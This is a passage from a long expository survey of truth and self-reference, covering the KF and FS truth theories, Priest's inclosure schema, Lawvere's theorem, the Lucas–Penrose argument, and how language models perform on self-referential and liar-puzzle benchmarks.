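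The drawbacks are greater than the list of valid arguments suggests. Proving a lemma and then using it means chaining two arguments, so we can no longer do this without checking that the lemma is not like L. "L is true and L is not true" is even a theorem, as it is for Priest. The strengthened liar is "This sentence is not strictly true", where "strictly true" means having the value 1. Defenders can reply that the three values are only a device for working out which arguments are valid, and do not describe a property that the language ought to express.

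A less explored option is to deny that every sentence follows from itself. If an argument is valid only when its conclusion is fully true whenever its premises are not false, "L, so L" is invalid. *Subreflexive Logic* (2026) studies, in general, logics in which a sentence need not follow from itself, and notes that giving up this principle is in a precise sense the mirror image of giving up chaining.

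### Axioms for truth

The theories KF and FS keep classical logic and approach truth from the other side. They add a predicate True to the language of PA, along with axioms for how it behaves, and we can then ask what follows. We again write True(φ) for True(⌜φ⌝). Two natural axioms are:

- *Negation:* True(¬φ) ↔ ¬True(φ).
- *Iteration:* True(True(φ)) ↔ True(φ).

The negation axiom, which makes True(¬φ) equivalent to ¬True(φ), is inconsistent with the iteration axiom, which makes True(True(t)) equivalent to True(t). Let L be the sentence ¬True(t), where t is a term for L's own code. Then True(L) is True(¬True(t)), which is equivalent to ¬True(True(t)) by the negation axiom, and so to ¬True(L) by the iteration axiom. True(L) is therefore equivalent to its own negation, which is a contradiction. Each theory keeps only one of the two axioms.

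FS, named after Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard, keeps the negation axiom. Under its other axioms, for instance, "φ and ψ" is true if and only if both parts are, and "every number is F" is true if and only if all its instances are. In place of axioms for iterated truth, it has two rules that let us infer True(φ) once we have proved φ, and φ once we have proved True(φ). FS describes the finite stages of revision theory.

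The drawback is ω-inconsistency, which McGee discovered in 1985. Let M be the sentence "Not all of the sentences M, 'M is true', '"M is true" is true' and so on are true".

1. Suppose that M does not hold. Then every sentence on the list is true.
2. In particular, M is true. By the axioms for "not" and "every", it follows that not all the sentences after M on the list are true. This contradicts step 1, so FS proves M.
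3. By the first rule, FS also proves "M is true", then "'M is true' is true", and so on.

Thus, for each sentence on the list, FS proves that that sentence is true, but it also proves that they are not all true. *Development Processes* (2025) calls this the theory's main philosophical drawback, because it means the axioms cannot all be true if the only numbers are the ordinary natural numbers. FS's theorems about arithmetic itself are still all correct.

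KF, named after Kripke and the American logician Solomon Feferman, keeps iteration and describes Kripke's fixed points. It has an axiom for each line of Kleene's tables, such as the axiom that "not both φ and ψ" is true if and only if the negation of φ or the negation of ψ is true. *Minimising Disquotational Truth* (2026) states Feferman's theorem that a set of sentences is a fixed point if and only if KF's axioms hold when we interpret "true" as that set. KF therefore does not single out the least fixed point or settle whether the truth-teller is true.

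KF proves that L is true if and only if its negation is, so either both are true or neither is. If we add the axiom that no sentence is true together with its negation, the theory proves that L is not true. Since this is what L states, the theory also proves L, so anyone who accepts the theory asserts L while denying that L is true. If we instead add the axiom that every sentence or its negation is true, the theory proves both "not L" and that L is true. Feferman's critics find such mismatches unacceptable. Defenders reply that L has no basis in facts outside the language, so it is right not to call it true. A related theory, PKF, avoids the mismatches by reasoning in Kleene's logic throughout, which gives up classical logic again.

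We can compare such theories, which use a single word "true", by how many of Tarski's levels they can reconstruct. FS recovers all the finite ones. KF also recovers infinite levels, up to a position called ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, where ω is the first position after all the finite ones. Halbach showed that the T-schema alone gives the same arithmetical theorems as KF if we restrict it to sentences in which "true" is inside an even number of negations. According to *Supervaluations, truth, and intuitionistic logic* (2025), Andrea Cantini's theory VF, which describes supervaluations, is as strong as a theory of least fixed points called ID₁ and can prove things that KF cannot. But in VF the truth of a compound sentence does not depend only on the truth of its parts.

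Newer classical theories add a predicate for "determinate" and allow the T-schema for determinate sentences. Kentaro Fujimoto and Halbach published one such theory, CD, in 2024. It proves that L is not determinate, which KF alone cannot do. The strengthened liar is the sentence Z, "Z is not both determinate and true". Suppose Z is determinate. Then Z amounts to "Z is not true", and the T-schema holds for it, which gives a contradiction. So Z is not determinate, and therefore not both determinate and true. This is Z itself, so the theory proves Z.

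Every classical theory that restricts the T-schema in this way proves such a sentence and also proves that it is not determinate. The two results are compatible, but adding the rule that whatever we prove is determinate would produce a contradiction. Some philosophers regard the two results as the liar's revenge, while others think they are correct for a sentence like Z.

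## Whether the family has one structure

Theories of truth do not deal with sets, and the set theories that avoid Russell's paradox do not deal with truth. Separate solutions are reasonable if the liar paradox and Russell's paradox are different problems, but if they are the same problem, a solution that covers only one of them has probably missed the cause.

### Russell and Ramsey

In 1908 Russell examined the liar, Richard's paradox, his own paradox and several others, and found that each describes something in terms of a collection that includes it. For example, Richard's phrase defines a number by referring to all the phrases that define numbers, including itself. Russell called this fault a vicious circle. He proposed that if something can be defined only in terms of a whole collection, it cannot belong to that collection, and he enforced this rule by sorting sets, properties and propositions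 into levels.

This rule excludes too much. The English philosopher Frank Ramsey pointed out that we can, without contradiction, describe a man as the tallest in a group he belongs to. Ahmad (2022), in *A Recipe for Paradox*, adds that the truth-teller has the feature Russell objected to but is not paradoxical.

In 1925 Ramsey divided the paradoxes into logical and semantic ones. Russell's paradox is logical because it involves only logical and mathematical notions, such as "set" and "member". The liar and the paradoxes of Grelling, Richard and Berry are semantic because they also involve notions about language, such as "true" and "defines". A much simpler system of levels is enough to solve the logical paradoxes. Ramsey concluded that mathematicians had to solve only these and could leave the semantic ones to the study of language and thought.

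Ramsey's division depends on vocabulary, but we have seen that Grelling's and Russell's paradoxes match line by line despite their different vocabularies. Eldridge-Smith (2015) shows that two paradoxes with the same vocabulary can also work differently. In Grelling's paradox, the contradiction arises only when we apply "is not true of itself" to itself. Eldridge-Smith compares this with a predicate U that is true of a thing if and only if U is not true of that thing. U gives a contradiction for everything, including the Eiffel Tower. Both paradoxes have counterparts about sets. U's counterpart is a set that has x as a member if and only if it does not have x as a member. It therefore seems better to classify paradoxes by how the contradiction arises than by their vocabulary.

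### Priest's inclosure schema

Graham Priest revived the idea of a single form in 1994. He started from a theorem in a 1905 paper by Russell, although *Russell's Schema, Not Priest's Inclosure* (2009) argues that Russell's theorem is not the same as Priest's schema. The schema has a set w, a property Q that sets may have, and a function δ, which meet these conditions:

- **Existence:** There is a set w of all the things with some property P, and w has the property Q.
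- **Transcendence:** If y is a subset of w and has Q, then δ(y) is not in y.
- **Closure:** If y is a subset of w and has Q, then δ(y) is in w.

So δ takes any suitable collection of things with P and produces another thing with P that is not in the collection. This leads to a contradiction only when we apply δ to w, the collection of everything with P. Since w is a subset of itself, δ(w) is both in w and not in w.

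For Russell's paradox, w is the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, every set has Q, and δ(y) is y. Let y be any subset of w. If y were a member of itself, it would be in w, and so would not be a member of itself. Hence y is not a member of itself, which is Transcendence, and so y is in w, which is Closure. When y is w, we have Russell's contradiction.

For the liar, w is the set of true sentences, Q is the property of having a name, and δ(y) is the sentence "This sentence is not in y". Let y be a named set of true sentences. If δ(y) were in y, it would be true, and so would not be in y. Hence δ(y) is not in y, which makes it true, and so it is in w. If y is the set of theorems of PA, δ(y) amounts to Gödel's sentence, which is true but unprovable in PA. If y is the set of all true sentences, δ(y) is the liar sentence.

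The schema also fits a paradox that mentions neither truth nor membership. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes William Zwicker's game "hypergame", from 1987. The first player chooses any game that must end after finitely many moves, and the second player makes the first move in it. Hypergame must itself end, because it lasts one move longer than the chosen game. But then the first player can choose hypergame, the second can choose it again, and so on for ever. In the schema, w is the set of all games that must end, and δ(y) is the version of hypergame in which the players choose from y.

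### The case for true contradictions

Priest combines the schema with the principle of uniform solution, "same kind of paradox, same kind of solution". The usual solutions are not uniform. Set theorists deny that Russell's set exists, while Kripke keeps the liar sentence and denies that it has a truth value. For each paradox, Priest accepts that the set w exists and that δ(w) is both in it and not in it, which requires a logic in which a contradiction does not imply everything. *Two objections to Priest's Inclosure Schema*, a blog post, reports his claim that only dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true, gives a uniform solution.

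Denying Existence in every case seems to be a consistent alternative. Terzian (2021) examines Priest's demand for uniformity on the assumption that set theorists have already solved their own paradoxes. If they have, uniformity might seem to favour extending their solution to truth by denying that there is a set of all true sentences.

Denying Existence would block Priest's version of the liar, but not the ordinary one, because the ordinary liar sentence L, "L is not true", does not mention a set. It therefore fails as a uniform solution. The same difference between the two versions also damages Priest's argument, since his version relies on an assumption that the ordinary liar does not need.

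The function δ raises a further doubt about whether the schema explains the liar. The sentence δ(y) has to refer to y by some name, and a set can have many names, so δ is a proper function only if we fix which name to use, such as the alphabetically first. But any other name would also lead to the contradiction, so it is hard to see how this choice could be part of the explanation.

### Curry's paradox and the schema

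Curry's paradox is the best-known omission. Let δ(y) be "If this sentence is in y, then snow is black", where y is again a set of true sentences. Curry's reasoning shows that δ(y) is true, which gives Closure. For Transcendence, we argue that if δ(y) were in y, snow would be black, and it is not. This step depends on the colour of snow, so we can't use it if we replace "black" with "white". The paradox is just as bad in that case, because we can still prove that snow is white without any evidence about snow.

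Priest accepts this and says that Curry paradoxes "belong to a quite different family", because they do not involve negation. This is unconvincing, because Prior had already shown that "if …, then F" has every property of "not" that the argument needs. Ahmad adds further similarities. For instance, classical logic proves "p, or if p, then F" for every F, just as it proves "p or not p".

*Further thoughts on Priest's Inclosure Schema* suggests that Priest's aim has changed. In 1994 he offered the schema as an account of the paradoxes of self-reference, but he now tends to speak of "inclosure paradoxes", meaning any that fit the schema. The post compares the earlier aim to arithmetic, which describes numbers we already had in mind, and the later one to group theory, which describes anything that satisfies its axioms. On the later view, it is interesting that Curry's paradox doesn't fit the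 schema, but this doesn't count against the schema.

But then the schema gives no reason to expect a single solution to all the paradoxes of self-reference. Priest himself needs two, because Curry's paradox also requires him to restrict the rules for "if".

### Arguments that fit too easily

Cantor's proof that no list contains all the real numbers also fits the schema. Let w be the set of real numbers, Q the property of being listable, and δ(y) the number we get by changing the digits on the diagonal of a list of y. Mathematicians conclude that w does not have Q, and they do not regard the proof as a paradox.

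Priest replies that an argument counts as an inclosure paradox only if the conditions are true, a requirement that also excludes the village barber. *Two objections to Priest's Inclosure Schema* counters that people facing a paradox often disagree about exactly this question of whether the premises are acceptable. It gives the example of Galileo, who found it paradoxical that there are as many square numbers as numbers. Cantor followed the same reasoning and accepted the conclusion.

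Priest himself noticed that any contradiction can be made to fit the schema. Suppose that an object a both has and lacks a property P. Let w be the set of things with P, let Q be a property that only w has, and let δ(w) be a. Priest answers that in a genuine case the schema must explain why the contradiction arises, and he suggests that the value of δ should depend on its input.

Ahmad objects that these requirements are not part of the schema, and that dependence on the input is not enough. Zeno argued that a runner can never start, because she must first cover half the distance, and before that a quarter, and so on. Let w be the set of things that do not move, and let δ(y) be the heaviest object outside y. By definition, δ(y) is not in y. But it is in w, because even if it seems to move, it does not move if Zeno is right. Applied to w, the schema then yields the contradiction that δ(w)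 is both in w and not in w, which has nothing to do with self-reference.

Priest welcomes one of the unexpected cases. Suppose people stand in a line from very tall to very short, each a millimetre shorter than the one before. Let w be the set of tall people in the line and, for any set y of people in w, let δ(y) be the first person in the line who is not in y. This person is either at the front or only a millimetre shorter than someone tall, and so must be tall. When y is w, the first person who is not tall is therefore tall. This is a version of the sorites paradox, and Priest (2010), in *Inclosures, Vagueness, and Self-Reference*, concludes that it should have the same kind of solution as the liar.

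Ahmad concludes the opposite, that the schema is too broad, because nothing in the line of people refers to itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Riccardo Bruni and Lorenzo Rossi (2023) unite the two paradoxes in a different way, by tracing both to a general form of indiscernibility.

### How finely to divide kinds

Nicholas Smith objected in 2000 that two things can be of the same kind at one level of abstraction and of different kinds at another, so we can't apply the principle of uniform solution until we choose a level. Priest replied in *On the Principle of Uniform Solution* (2000) that the right level is that of the relevant cause, which for paradoxes of self-reference is the level of the inclosure schema. Ladov (2023) counters that the principle relies on too shallow a diagnosis of the causes.

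Priest is right that we should look for causes, but this does not answer Smith, because rival theories differ on what the cause is. A follower of Kripke will say that the liar arises from ungroundedness, which has no role in the sorites. Priest also does not always give the same solution to paradoxes that share a derivation. The barber's contradiction is derived in the same way as Russell's, yet Priest does not conclude that a contradictory barber exists.

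### A recipe that includes Curry

Ahmad proposes a different common structure, with three ingredients:

1. A predicate P with two rules. Once we have proved φ, we may infer P(φ), and from P(φ) we may always infer φ.
2. A way of using P to build, from any sentence A, a sentence mA that works like a denial of A. If A leads to a contradiction, then mA is provable.
3. A sentence S that is equivalent to mS.

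For the liar, P is "true" and mA is "A is not true". For Curry's paradox, mA is "if A is true, then F". This conditional is provable whenever A leads to a contradiction, since a contradiction implies F. The same recipe applies to both paradoxes, whatever F is.

The rules for P are weaker than the T-schema, but they are enough to derive a contradiction. They are the two rules for knowledge that we used in the paradox of the knower, and that argument works for any predicate that satisfies them.

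Provability in a fixed theory generally satisfies only the rule from a proof of φ to P(φ). Ahmad notes that Gödel's proof does not use the other rule, and that Löb's theorem assumes just one instance of it. Unlike the inclosure schema, the recipe therefore identifies what a paradox has that a limiting theorem lacks.

The recipe excludes the truth-teller because "A is true" does not work like a denial of A, and it excludes the sorites because the two rules make no sense for "tall". It also produces new paradoxes. For example, if whatever we prove is undeniable, and whatever is undeniable is true, then "This sentence is not undeniable" leads to a contradiction.

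Ahmad considers three kinds of uniform solution: restricting the rules for every such predicate, banning all the self-referential sentences in question, or restricting the reuse or chaining of premises. Ahmad prefers the last because one change deals with every case. But this change also affects ordinary mathematical proofs, so someone who thinks we were simply wrong about the rules for "undeniable" has no reason to accept it. Like the inclosure schema, the recipe doesn't determine what we should give up.

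### What Lawvere's theorem explains

Ahmad's recipe is for semantic paradoxes, while Lawvere's fixed-point theorem also covers Cantor's theorem and the halting argument. Lawvere's theorem handles Curry's paradox well. Let g map the truth value of a sentence p to the truth value of "if p, then F". If the table has the row that the proof needs, g has a fixed point. But if F is false, g swaps true and false and so has no fixed point. F must therefore be true. This argument works for every F and uses no facts about F's subject matter.

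Lawvere was not trying to define what a paradox is, so the fact that his theorem also covers Cantor's proof is not an objection to it. In his commentary, he remarks that many people found it hard to see how Russell could "re-christen" Cantor's theorem as a paradox.

The theorem has other limits, as Lawvere's treatment of Tarski's theorem shows. He assumes that the theory has a term for substituting into formulas and that a suitable relation connects codes with sentences. He says only that these assumptions are "often realizable" and gives Gödel numbers as an illustration. The rest of the proof takes a few lines, but showing that PA satisfies the assumptions requires nearly everything we needed for the diagonal lemma, including the encoding of sequences as remainders and the proof that PA can carry out the calculations.

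In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger proved that arithmetic with addition but without multiplication is complete. Lawvere's theorem does not apply to this theory because the theory cannot express substitution into its own formulas. Even where the theorem applies, we must show separately that a theory is sound before concluding that it leaves G undecided.

We also can't tell from the theorem which premise to reject. In the halting problem, only the existence of the program H is in doubt, but in the liar paradox there are several candidates, such as the T-schema and classical logic.

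Lawvere's claim to have demystified Gödel's theorem is therefore only partly right. He was reacting to people who called it the most significant result of the twentieth century, some of whom he suspected of wanting to replace science with belief. nLab's *incompleteness theorem* makes a similar point more carefully, calling the diagonal argument the "punchline", one of many such arguments that mathematicians know well, and treating the coding as the technical core of Gödel's work. Lawvere's algebra explains the diagonal argument but assumes that arithmetic can describe its own proofs, which is a separate discovery.

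### Beliefs about beliefs

Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, extend the diagonal argument to people who have beliefs about each other's beliefs. The paradox they analyse comes from a 2006 paper on game theory by Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler. In each of her states of mind, Ann considers some of Bob's states possible, and in each of his, Bob considers some of Ann's possible. Ann *believes* something about Bob if it holds in every state of his that she considers possible. She *assumes* it if the states she considers possible are exactly those in which it holds. The same definitions apply to Bob.

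Let p be any property of Ann's states. Suppose that in some state a, Ann considers at least one of Bob's states possible and believes that Bob assumes that her state has p.

1. In each state of Bob's that Ann considers possible in a, Bob considers exactly those states of Ann's possible that have p.
2. So a has p if and only if Ann, in a, considers possible a state in which Bob considers a possible. Call the property on the right q.
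3. Now let p be the property of not having q. Then a has q if and only if it does not.

So no model of Ann and Bob can contain such a state a for every property that its own language can express.

We can see the diagonal in a table whose rows and columns are both Ann's states. The entry in row a and column x is 1 if Ann, when in state a, considers possible a state in which Bob considers x possible. The diagonal of this table is q. Abramsky and Zvesper show that the argument also works for longer chains, such as when Ann believes that Bob believes that Carol assumes something about Ann. They add to Lawvere an explanation of how self-application can arise through other people.

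Some models avoid the paradox because the operations on truth values that their language can define all have fixed points. If a language has "and", "or", "every" and "some" but no negation, these operations are all monotone, and so have fixed points under general conditions. Kripke's construction works for the same reason.

### A fixed-point theorem with codes

*Gödel coding on fibrations and geminal categories* (2026) fills part of the gap that Lawvere left. Equivalent sentences can have different codes, so its theorem assumes codes for formulas and for what we substitute into them. It also assumes two operations on codes. One corresponds to substitution, and the other takes a formula's code to the code of the numeral for that code. For PA, both are simple computable functions.

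With these assumptions, the thesis derives the diagonal lemma itself. It argues that Lawvere's theorem works well for negative results such as Tarski's, but that the theorem does not seem to cover the construction of sentences and programs that refer to their own codes.

The thesis also finds that the standard proof of Löb's theorem uses the general fixed-point theorem twice. The first use is the diagonal lemma, which provides the self-referential sentence ψ. The second is the derivation of φ from ψ, where the statement that an implication is provable takes the place of a code for that implication. This second use explains why the proof still looks like a diagonal argument after ψ has been constructed.

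### Formulas with an unseen clause

In November 2026, Luo and Xu compared Gödel's sentence with a question about formulas that an observer has only partly seen. The formulas consist of clauses such as "x or not y", and a formula is satisfiable if some choice of truth values for its letters makes every clause true. Suppose that a formula has four clauses and the observer has seen three:

- x or y
- x or not y
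- not x or y

The clauses "x or y", "x or not y" and "not x or y" are all true only if x and y are both true. Repeating "x or y" as a fourth clause leaves the formula satisfiable, but adding "not x or not y" makes it unsatisfiable. The first three clauses therefore do not determine whether the four-clause formula is satisfiable, just as the axioms of a theory T do not determine whether its Gödel sentence G is true.

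Luo and Xu derive both results from one lemma. The lemma concerns a test that answers "yes", "no" or "don't know" and is never wrong, and a statement that is true if and only if the test does not answer "yes" to it. As with a halting test that is never wrong, the only possible answer is "don't know", so the statement is true. For G, the test checks whether T proves or refutes a sentence. For the formulas, the test is given only three clauses, and we choose the fourth after it answers, making the formula unsatisfiable if the answer was "yes" and satisfiable otherwise.

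They also prove when replacing one unseen clause with another that uses the same letters can make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. This is possible if and only if all solutions of the other clauses give those letters the same values. If the original formula has only one solution, this condition holds exactly when the unseen clause is redundant.

The result about clauses is precise, but it only slightly resembles Gödel's sentence. In the table that Luo and Xu construct for the formulas, every column is constant because each test receives the same observation every time. The argument therefore doesn't need self-application, since the two possible fourth clauses already show that the answer is open. Seeing the fourth clause settles the question, whereas knowing all the axioms of T does not make G provable in T. Luo and Xu also use the comparison to motivate a hypothesis about how long any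 algorithm must take to test certain formulas for satisfiability. But their theorem applies only to methods that see part of a formula, and an ordinary algorithm can read all of it.

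## Minds, machines and tests of reasoning about self-reference

A consistent theory T does not prove its Gödel sentence G, yet we seem able to see that G is true. In 1961 the Oxford philosopher John Lucas concluded from this that the mind is not a machine. Gödel's theorems also apply to AI systems, since these are programs. Some researchers have used diagonal arguments to predict that language models must make mistakes, and others have tested how well these models reason about self-reference.

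### The Lucas–Penrose argument

Suppose someone claims that Lucas's mathematical mind works like a certain computer. The theorems of arithmetic that this computer can produce by fixed rules form a theory T whose axioms a program can recognise. Lucas replies by constructing the Gödel sentence G of T. If T is consistent, the computer cannot prove G, but Lucas can see that G is true, so he is not that computer. The same reply works against any other computer. The physicist Roger Penrose defended versions of this argument in books published in 1989 and 1994, and concluded that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate.

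The weak step in Lucas's argument is his claim that he "can see" that G is true. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam had pointed out in 1960 that in general we can prove only "if T is consistent, then G", and T proves this too. To conclude that G is true, Lucas has to know that T is consistent. He can reasonably claim to know this when T is PA, but here T is supposed to contain everything that a human mathematician can prove, and the program that generates it might be as complicated as a brain. Nobody could tell by inspection whether such a theory is consistent. Even experts can miss an inconsistency in a short list of axioms, as Frege did in his own until Russell wrote to him about it.

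Lucas replied that whoever proposes the machine must say whether it is consistent. If it is inconsistent, it proves every statement, including 1 = 0, which no sane person does. If it is consistent, Lucas can assert G. But in the second case Lucas is relying on the other person's word, and the machine could use the same assurance by adding Con(T) to its axioms. It would then have a new Gödel sentence, Lucas would need a new assurance, and so on. The first case assumes that anyone with inconsistent beliefs will assert everything. People often hold contradictory beliefs without doing so, and a program can also detect a contradiction and withdraw a claim. Turing made a related point in a 1947 lecture, saying that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

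A sentence like G can also be written about Lucas. In 1962 C. H. Whiteley suggested, in effect, "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but this hardly shows that their minds surpass his.

Penrose later gave an argument that does not require inspecting T. Suppose that I know my mathematical reasoning to be sound, and that I am T. Let T′ be T with the added axiom "I am T". On these suppositions T′ is sound, so I can conclude that its Gödel sentence is true. But whatever I can conclude from "I am T" is a theorem of T′, and T′ does not prove its own Gödel sentence. Penrose infers that I am not T. The philosopher David Chalmers objected in 1995 that the contradiction arises from the first supposition, that I know my own reasoning to be sound. The paradox of the knower derives a contradiction from much the same supposition without mentioning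 machines, so the contradiction in Penrose's argument does not show that "I am T" is false.

What does follow is more modest. If everything I can prove is exactly what T proves, and T is consistent, then I cannot prove that T is consistent. So if I am a machine, either I do not know which one, or I cannot prove that it is consistent. Paul Benacerraf drew roughly this conclusion in 1967. Timothy Carlson later showed that an ideal reasoner can consistently know that it is some machine, and that everything it knows is true, as long as it does not know which machine it is. (Carlson treats "it is known that" as an operator on sentences, which avoids the paradox of the knower.)

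### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a more careful conclusion in a 1951 lecture. Suppose that all the sentences of arithmetic that human mathematicians could ever prove, given unlimited time, are true. If a program can list them, they form a theory to which the first incompleteness theorem applies. The theory's Gödel sentence is then true, but no human could ever prove or refute it. So either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are problems in arithmetic that humans can never solve. Gödel believed the first alternative, but he did not think that his theorem proved it.

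The disjunction follows from its assumptions, but these concern mathematicians with unlimited time and paper. Real mathematicians will prove only finitely many theorems, and a program can list any finite set of theorems. Therefore, no contest between people and computers could show that Gödel's first alternative is correct.

### Diagonal arguments about language models

A language model is a program that takes a text and returns a text. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli used a diagonal argument to conclude that every such model must give some wrong answers. A version of the argument uses a table with models as rows, prompts as columns and each model's answer as the entry. We define the correct answer to prompt n as some text that differs from the answers of models 0 to n. Model 5 is therefore wrong about prompt 5 and every prompt after it.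 A program that can run all the listed models can also compute the correct answers.

These answers are "correct" only because we defined them that way. If prompt 7 is "What is 2 + 2?" and one of the first eight models answers "4", then "4" counts as wrong. We could do the same to a person by defining the correct answer to each question as something she does not say.

The halting problem provides questions whose answers do not depend on the model being asked. A model that always answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether a program halts on an input must be wrong infinitely often. If it made only finitely many mistakes, we could correct them with a table and obtain a test that solves the halting problem, which is impossible. A model that may also answer "don't know" need not make any mistakes.

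A model can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them very rarely. If it is wrong only about prompts 1, 10, 100 and so on, it makes seven mistakes in the first million. Atsushi Suzuki and colleagues argued in 2025 that with enough good training data, errors can become statistically negligible. The diagonal proof cannot rule this out. However people choose their prompts, some finite set of prompts accounts for at least 99.9 per cent of use, and a program with a table of correct answers to these would be wrong at most 0.1 per cent of the time. Nobody could compile such a table in practice, but because it is possible in principle, computability alone sets no minimum error rate. To explain why an actual model makes mistakes, we have to look at its training and the questions people ask it.

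Undecidability also does not prevent AI from solving hard problems. In December 2026, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis on the website LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove since 1859. This is compatible with what Gödel and Turing proved, because a machine that searches through all possible proofs will eventually find a proof of any provable statement. The obstacle was the length of the search, which AI has greatly shortened.

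Some of the AI results are about self-reference. Claude wrote the computer-checked proof of Gödel's second theorem that Coquand describes, and is a named author of the 2026 theorem on graphs and kernels. But a model that can prove theorems about self-reference may still make mistakes with simple self-referential sentences, so we need to test for those mistakes separately.

### Sentences about their own words

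Thrush, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *I am a Strange Dataset*, tested sentences that describe their own wording. Each item has a beginning and two possible endings:

> The number of words in this sentence is … eight / nine.

The beginning has eight words and the ending adds a ninth, so "nine" makes the sentence true. All the items work this way. The false ending would be true of the beginning alone, so a model that doesn't count the ending as part of the sentence will choose the false one.

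Four experts wrote the 200 test items. In one task, the researchers checked whether a model gave a sentence's true ending a higher probability than its false one. In the other, the model judged finished sentences as true or false. Most models scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, while people without special training scored 89 to 93 per cent, depending on the measure. GPT-4 was the only model clearly above chance on every measure the researchers could apply to it, scoring 59 to 66 per cent.

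These scores do not show that self-reference was the difficulty. Thrush and colleagues rewrote 95 of the items so that one sentence described another, replacing "this sentence" with "the following sentence". Most models still scored near chance, so they could not reliably count or locate words in any sentence. GPT-4 did better on the rewritten items on all five measures, but only one difference, of 12 points, was statistically significant. GPT-4 sometimes gave the right answer for a wrong reason. For example, it correctly accepted a sentence stating that the digit 1 appears in it "1 plus one times". The digit does appear twice, but GPT-4's explanation counted it once and then added the word "one".

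Scores from newer models on this dataset are hard to find, and *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) still cites the 2024 results. The closest recent evidence is in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026), which asked 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, to write texts that met constraints drawn from 36 kinds. One constraint required a sentence that correctly states how many words it contains. On average, the models met it about 22 per cent of the time when it was the only constraint, and 13 per cent of the time across all tests, which included up to eleven other constraints.

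This is surprisingly low, because a model can easily solve the task by writing "This sentence has … words", counting the gap as one word, and filling in "five". These averages do not show how the best models did. The models met a constraint on divisibility only 24 per cent of the time, which suggests that counting may again be part of the problem. Without a matched task, such as stating the length of another sentence, we cannot tell how much self-reference adds to the difficulty.

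### Puzzles about who tells the truth

Most tests of reasoning about sentences that mention truth use puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. If A says that B is a knave, then exactly one of them is a knight. Early models did badly because they made basic errors. *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire* (2024) found that some assumed that knights lie or that knaves tell the truth.

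The "Web of Lies" task in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) is a later version of such puzzles. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high setting, solved all the puzzles in an older set but only 28.8 per cent of those in a set where cycles leave some speakers' honesty undetermined. The two sets were not matched, so other differences may account for part of the gap.

*Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) raised a model's accuracy on this task from 52 to 90 per cent by improving the prompt. With the first prompt, which only explained the rules, the model tended to reason in circles. The improved prompt made it start from an "anchor" and follow a single chain of deductions. This method works well when a puzzle has a starting point, but some solvable puzzles have none.

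### Phantom paradoxes

Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, studied exactly these puzzles. The simplest example has three speakers:

- A says that B is true.
- B says that C is false.
- C says that A is false and B is true.

We cannot settle A before B, B before C, or C before A or B. If we begin with every value unknown, as in Kripke's construction, all three stay unknown. Guessing and revising does not necessarily help either. If we guess that all three are false and repeatedly re-evaluate them together, we get only B true, then all three, then only A, then only B again, and the cycle repeats.

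We can solve the puzzle by considering two cases. Suppose B is true. Then A is true, so C is false, and B is right to say so. Now suppose B is false. Then A is false, and C is false too, because C says that B is true. But then B is right about C, which contradicts the supposition. So the only solution is that A and B are true and C is false.

Bae calls it a phantom paradox when a model reports a contradiction in a system like this one. The main experiment used 56 circular systems of four to six utterances, each with exactly one solution. The models had to say whether a particular utterance was true, false, underdetermined or inconsistent. The prompt told them to use only two truth values and to consider every assignment of them. "Inconsistent" meant that no assignment satisfied all the conditions, so it was always a wrong answer.

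Each system had two matched versions, or twins. We can build them for the three speakers above:

- **Grounded twin:** Replace references that close a cycle with the values they have in the solution. C then says "false and true", while A and B stay the same. Now C is false, so B is true, so A is true.
- **Constraint twin:** State the same conditions as a list of clauses, such as "B or C" and "not B or not C", with no utterances about truth. The solution is the same, but finding it still requires a search.

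Bae tested four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The figures are percentages of answers:

| | "Inconsistent": circular | "Inconsistent": grounded | "Inconsistent": constraint | Correct: circular | Correct: grounded | Correct: constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 | 4 | 4 | 17 | 71 | 13 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 55 | 44 | 23 | 16 | 38 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52 | 8 | 4 | 30 | 83 | 9 |
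| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13 | 1 | 5 | 64 | 98 | 30 |
| Average | 45 | 14 | 9 | 32 | 72 | 18 |

On average, the models called the circular systems "inconsistent" 31.0 percentage points more often than they did the grounded twins. The difference was statistically significant for every model except Llama-3.2-11B, which also called many of the grounded twins inconsistent.

The constraint twins are good evidence that the difference is not only due to the grounded twins being easier. The models got even fewer constraint twins right than circular texts, but seldom called them inconsistent, and their most common mistake was to call them underdetermined. Bae also considered whether the circular texts were simply unfamiliar, but all four models gave them a higher probability per token than the grounded ones. When Bae compared the circular texts with non-circular controls matched for probability and length,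 the difference was 37.1 points, though most of these controls were the grounded twins again. The word "true" was not responsible either, since texts describing registers that are on or off gave a similar difference of 32.1 points.

Individual answers were not very stable. When Bae reran 256 of the questions one at a time instead of in batches, only 175 answers stayed the same. But the average difference on these questions was 30.5 points, close to the original run's 27.3, so the difference does not depend on a few lucky answers.

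The models also correctly called 64 per cent of the inconsistent circular systems inconsistent, but they gave the same answer for 43 per cent of the solvable ones. When Bae restated the inconsistent systems as clauses, the share of correct answers fell from 64 to 16 per cent. Much of the models' apparent ability to recognise paradoxes therefore came from a tendency to treat circular statements as contradictory.

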